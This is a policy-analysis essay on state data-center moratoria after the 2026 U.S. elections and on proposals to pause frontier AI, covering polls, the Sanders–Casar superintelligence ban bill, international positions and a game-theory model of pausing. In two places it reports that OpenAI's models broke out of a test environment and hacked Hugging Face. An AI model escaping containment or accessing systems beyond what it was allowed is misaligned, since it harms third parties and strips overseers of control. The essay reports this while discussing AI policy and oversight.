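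Several candidates seem to have understood this. Acton would let projects go ahead if they use union labor, pay all their utility costs and build on old industrial land. Hinojosa also asked for union labor. These labor conditions give construction unions a reason to accept a pause they might otherwise have fought, which makes the pause less politically risky without changing what candidates promise electricity customers.

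Some of the construction will move to other states. Cleanview asked whether developers would choose Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, where candidates who wanted a moratorium lost. The Associated Press reported that Morgan Stanley expected the country to split into areas open to data centers and areas closed to them. A pause in one state would do less to hold down its electricity bills if the new sites were on the same regional grid.

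### Since the election

None of the new governors takes office until January, so their pauses are still promises. Abbott's decision to lift his pause gave developers about two months to get permits before Hinojosa could impose another. Regulators soon approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, expected the rush to make Democrats demand a firmer position from Hinojosa, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Promising a pause can therefore lead developers to build some data centers sooner.

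Johnson had pointed out just after the election that Hinojosa could leave Abbott's moratorium in place. Now she will have to order one herself, and opponents can hold her responsible for it. She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill filed in the Texas Senate on November 12 would set rules on water, grid connections and tax breaks from September 2027. Its sponsor and 15 joint authors make up a majority of the chamber. Hinojosa promised a moratorium only until new laws pass, so the bill could give her a reason to end it.

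Other governors also face limits on their plans. Keisha Lance Bottoms has said she will immediately sign an order for Georgia's pause. Acton called on Ohio's legislature to pass her conditional moratorium, but Republicans still control both chambers. Ayotte will put hers in a budget that takes effect in July 2027 at the earliest. Crowley said after the election that he was still discussing what to propose.

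New Mexico has moved furthest. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival," according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December, lawmakers were drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to pause large projects on her first day. Nathan Small, chair of the state House appropriations committee, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a huge data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI, but now supports a moratorium. He said constituents had told him they were worried about electricity prices and water.

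Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four legislators, thinks that people who brought Project Jupiter to the state are now backing the pause to weaken the rules that will follow. Asked about her criticism, Small said only that he was focused on protecting communities and on a strong state response. The legislature meets in January. The rules it writes for the period after the moratorium will be better evidence of the late supporters' sincerity than their support for the pause, because those rules will apply to companies that are ready to build.

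## Pausing frontier AI: what polls say and what national governments have done

A pause on frontier AI would stop companies from training more capable systems, which the data-center moratoria still allowed. By early December 2026 no national government had ordered one, although in several polls more Americans favored a pause than opposed it. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT interrupted one company's service for four weeks but did not restrict its research.

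### How the question changes the answer

In February 2026, 63% of U.S. adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on September 24–28, and 64% chose "too quickly," including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

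Between those two polls, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Leaders of the main AI companies also called for a slowdown. The polls' nearly identical results suggest that this news persuaded few more people, but the two questions may not be fully comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure" and AP-NORC recorded hardly anyone.

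In a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, most wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped (*Will AI harm humans?*). The poll also found support for developing AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too.

Other pollsters asked people to choose between caution and an alternative. The questions in the table come from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

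| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris for Axios, 2025 | Develop AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop it carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate it strictly because of the risks | Regulate it minimally to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
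| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose them | 68% to 25% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks | Continue it for significant benefits | 48% to 31% |

Mentioning China did little to reduce support for the cautious option in the Fox poll, probably because a country can develop AI carefully and still stay ahead. Public First asked more directly whether people would let their country fall behind. Nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind for safety.

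The last two polls in the table are the most useful to compare, because they came within about a week of each other and asked about nearly the same thing. The margin in favor of a pause was 43 points in the earlier poll and 17 in the later one. Events don't explain the gap, since the later poll came just after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on his own industry to slow down.

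Wording probably explains most of the difference between the two polls. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just proposed, under which the pause would end once a regulator had set rules. Public First asked 2,064 adults online whether AI was already good enough that development should pause, and gave them a reason to say no. In the Public First poll, 22% didn't know, while only 7% in the Data for Progress poll took neither side.

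A pause seems to be more popular when it comes with a condition for ending it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. But 48% to 31% is probably the better guide to how a pause would fare in a real campaign, where opponents would talk about AI's benefits and China.

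Few of these questions mention a loss that respondents would bear themselves. Delayed breakthroughs and constraints on developers are abstract. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80% of people in the EU want careful regulation of AI even if developers face some constraints. The only burden mentioned there falls on developers. None of the five questions in the table mentions lost construction jobs or a fall in the value of retirement savings.

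Public First found similar opinions abroad when it polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on September 13–15. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

### An issue that ranks last

Support for a pause is weak evidence of how people will vote if few of them vote on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Alex Bores, a New York politician, commissioned the poll for an organization on AI that he had just launched. The result is more believable because his group had reason to hope for the opposite.

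The formula used earlier for New York shows how much this matters. Suppose 2% of voters rank AI first, the share who named data centers in New York, and a candidate's position could change the votes of half of them. Backing a pause then gains the candidate 0.43 percentage points with Data for Progress's 43-point margin and 0.17 with Politico's 17-point margin, so the choice of wording changes the result by about a quarter of a point. If 10% of voters ranked AI first, even the less favorable wording would yield 0.85 points. A politician who wants credit for a pause would therefore gain more by making people care about AI than by finding a better description of the pause.

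The ranking may understate how much AI matters to voters because, as with data centers, some who worry about it may name another issue, such as jobs. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would pause

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and published it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly everything.

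The bill combines a ban with a pause on developing advanced AI, which would last until a new cabinet-level department is running and has written safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and would need approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities. The length of the pause would depend on how fast the new department could hire people and write rules. If Congress quarreled over the department's budget, the pause would last longer, much as deadlock has kept companies from mining the international seabed.

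The ban would be permanent. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most news reports mention only systems that exceed human performance. The difference could matter a great deal, because the best systems on sale already match skilled people at many kinds of work, and a court might decide that the ban applies to them.

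The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction. Casar said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Opponents would surely claim otherwise, and the broad definition of precursors gives them some basis for doing so.

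The proposal faced long odds in the Republican Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress that meets in January, but bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If it passed, Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Early counts gave the Democrats 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, so the sponsors would need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted with them.

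Not every Democrat would support a pause. Senator John Fetterman called even Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers "China First," according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares Sanders's worry about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach." Two narrower bills, neither of which would order a general pause, have sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

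A bill that can't become law soon also lets politicians take a popular position with little risk. Sanders and Casar can ask voters to judge the idea of a pause, and nobody has lost a job or an investment because of their bill.

### Trump's refusal and the companies' promises

Trump opposes any such pause. In September he called the warnings about AI a hoax, which ended the brief prospect of a deal between the parties, Digi24 reports. On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control it. He also described AI development as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

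The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each release safe, and proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a global ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, answered that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it.

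Mousicos (2026) wrote in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that Congress had passed no law on AI in the month since Trump met AI company leaders at a summit at the end of September. The government was therefore relying on promises that companies could withdraw. Casar objected that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

Voluntary restraint suits a president who wants to avoid blame, because he hasn't stifled growth if the companies slow down, and he can point to their promises to be careful if they don't and something goes badly wrong. Weaver described this kind of buck-passing, though here the companies volunteered to take the responsibility. The tactic may not be working, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

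### Europe, Britain and China

In her annual speech in September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls to slow AI development. She invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI and preparing to invest billions in computing power. It also has almost no frontier developers, and the main exception is the French company Mistral. Like Scotland's fracking moratorium, an EU pause would therefore stop little at home, and most of the losses would fall abroad. It would also do little about systems trained in California.

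Britain has proposed international principles instead of a pause. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Governments could sign such a compact and still let their companies continue training AI.

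China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington the week Sanders published his bill, and AI safety was due to be central to his talks with Trump. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the two leaders to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Neither government has paused frontier AI development.

### The candidates for 2028

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. None embraced it and almost none criticized it, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). About half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, didn't reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to an answer: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

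Staying silent makes sense if a candidate thinks the issue could go either way. A candidate who praises the pause risks being accused of surrendering to China, while one who attacks it opposes something that about half of adults like. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested that the candidates were waiting for the November elections. Sanders, who is 85 and has already run for president twice, has less to lose.

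Warnings from inside the AI industry in September prompted some politicians to take public positions. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that speeds up independent oversight of AI companies and has state agencies study whether to require a kill switch. Maryland Governor Wes Moore published a plan to regulate AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, whose staff had earlier answered Axios by pointing to a bill about data centers' energy costs, now wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Van Hollen came closest to calling for a pause, but his statement commits him to much less than Sanders's bill does, and Newsom's study of a kill switch commits him to very little.

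### Why support has not become a pause

A pause on frontier AI would cost much more than the state moratoria on data centers because it would weaken the reason for finishing sites already under construction, many of which are meant to train and run the next generation of systems. The United States has 56.7 gigawatts under construction, or about $1.7 trillion of investment at the roughly $30 billion per gigawatt implied by Cleanview's figures. The loss would be smaller than that because existing systems would still need some of the capacity, but investors and building crews would feel it well before an election. Sanders himself thinks Trump is mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

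The people a pause would hurt are also well organized. The AI industry made Bores one of its top targets when he ran for Congress in New York, and he lost. One race can't show how much the industry's opposition contributed to his loss, but it could still discourage other candidates. A candidate considering whether to support a pause can be fairly sure that companies will strongly oppose them, but much less sure that voters, who rank AI last of 13 issues, will reward them.

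Neither major American party is clearly more trusted on AI, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better. A poll for NBC News in February and March had already found little trust in either party on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). An American party that adopted a pause now would lack the long record that the German Greens had on nuclear power, but it would also have no rival ahead of it. That is why Carlson called the Democrats' failure to claim the issue a "big strategic error" and worried that Vice President JD Vance might back a data-center moratorium before they did.

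Most voters have also not felt the harm a pause is meant to prevent. OpenAI's models hacked another company, and few voters would have noticed if nobody had told them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favors new technology, sees the polls as a familiar kind of technology panic. In every country Public First surveyed except Spain, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI, and Chilson expects fear to fade as they gain experience with it.

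Fear of AI may not fade as people gain experience with it. In Rutgers' August survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and worry was nearly as common among people who use it every day, at 48%. The share of Americans who said they were angry about it rose from 19% to 30% in less than two years, while use was spreading. Experience could just as easily make the fear more concrete, particularly for people who lose work to AI.

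### When pausing is a state's best choice

The argument about China is partly about a game between two states, each of which can pause frontier AI or continue. Invented scores make the choices easier to compare, and each state scores zero if both pause.

A state that continues gains 2 from the technology. If its rival pauses, it gains another 3 from pulling ahead, and the rival loses 3. Each state would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 2% if one state continues and 3% if both do, so each state's expected loss is 2 or 3 respectively. A state that continues alone then scores 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. The first number in each cell is State A's score.

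| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and score −1, although each would score 0 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 8% if one state continues and 12% if both do.

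| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −11, −3 |
| **A continues** | −3, −11 | −10, −10 |

If B pauses, A should pause too, because continuing alone now gives it a worse expected score. If B continues, A should still continue, though the advantage is small. Pausing gives A the better expected score if it thinks there is more than one chance in four that B will pause.

Pausing is a state's best choice regardless of what its rival does only if the state's own participation adds enough danger. In these examples, continuing while the rival continues is worth 5 to a state, 2 from the technology and 3 from not falling behind. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than 5, as it would if the probability of catastrophe were 8% with one state racing and 14% with two. If one state racing alone were as likely to cause a catastrophe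 as two, pausing alone would not reduce the danger, even if that likelihood were 50%. Someone can therefore be very afraid of superintelligence and still oppose a pause by one country, which seems to be the position of those in the industry who told Casar that they wanted an international agreement first.

An agreement that both sides can check rules out the two outcomes in which only one state pauses. Each state then compares both pausing, worth 0, with both continuing, worth −1 or −10 depending on the table, and prefers to pause. Sanders has this in mind when he cites the nuclear arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. How strict inspections must be depends on which table is right. In the first, each state would gain by cheating, so inspectors would have to catch it. In the second, cheating makes the cheater worse off, so each state only needs to be confident that the other has stopped.

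Trump in effect claimed that the reward for winning is enormous. Raising the payoff of 3 for pulling ahead makes continuing more attractive in every case. But he also told the UN that the United States leads China "by a lot," and a large lead weakens the case against a short pause, because the leader can stop for a few months and stay ahead.

The scores measure outcomes for countries, but elected leaders may weigh those outcomes differently. The gains from AI appear in growth figures within a presidential term, while a catastrophe might happen under a later leader. If a leader gives the catastrophe only a quarter of its real weight, the 8% and 12% in the second table produce expected losses of 2 and 3, the same as in the first. Two countries that would each pause if the other did could therefore have leaders who won't pause whatever the other country does.

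### Is calling for a pause bad politics?

People who want strict rules for AI disagree about whether asking for a pause helps them. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues that Europeans use AI, see its benefits and want rules, not bans, and that the left would be foolish to become associated with fear of AI while the right becomes associated with the future. Evidence from the US offers some support. CBS found that very few people want AI stopped, and most of the bipartisan effort in Congress has gone into audits and kill switches. On this view, demanding a pause lets opponents shift the debate from rules, where they are weak, to China.

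The opposite view is that the public is more willing to pause AI than its leaders are. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar proposal. Public opinion may also have shifted quickly. In 2024 Daniel Colson, whose AI Policy Institute campaigns for more caution, told TIME in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that stopping AI development "is not seen as an option." Two years later, about half of adults in six countries chose a pause.

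The best evidence that an early advocate can make a pause politically viable comes from data centers. In late 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a national moratorium on them, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates of both parties were promising state moratoriums. Someone had to propose the policy while it was unpopular with politicians, though public pressure may have won them over without Sanders.

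The polls suggest that both sides are partly right. The public supports a pause with a clear condition for ending it, such as a working regulator, but not an indefinite stop, so Emanuel's question is fair to put to a candidate. But the poll that ranked AI last of 13 issues weakens both sides' claims, since a position that few people vote on can't gain or lose a candidate many votes. Until more voters care, the main political risk in backing a pause is probably the industry's opposition.

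### Whether the data-center votes carry over

The November elections showed that voters will restrict data centers when asked directly, but they may not feel the same way about the AI systems inside them. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of AI and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels" of hostility toward the same thing.

A rough comparison of polls suggests that many people who oppose a local AI data center do not want to pause AI. In a Fox News poll that Axios cited in August, 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community, while 48% of adults in Politico's poll wanted to pause AI. If both figures described the same people, at least 22 in every 100 would oppose a local data center without wanting a pause. One poll covers voters and the other all adults, but the gap is large.

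People have different reasons for opposing data centers and frontier AI. Building a data center elsewhere would meet most of the local complaints about it, but moving AI research to another state would do nothing for someone who fears superintelligence. A town can also see the site where it refused a data center, while a voter who helped pause frontier AI would see no change, because the chatbot on their phone would work as before.

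Opposition to data centers may build support for restricting AI more through politicians than through voters. Candidates who won while attacking data centers now have a record of opposing AI companies, and their former allies in the industry have less reason to support them. They would therefore risk less by backing restrictions on AI itself than a politician new to the subject would. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill in the Congress that meets in January, the number of Democrats who campaigned against data centers and then sign on to it will be an early sign of how far they expect voters who oppose data centers to support restricting AI too.
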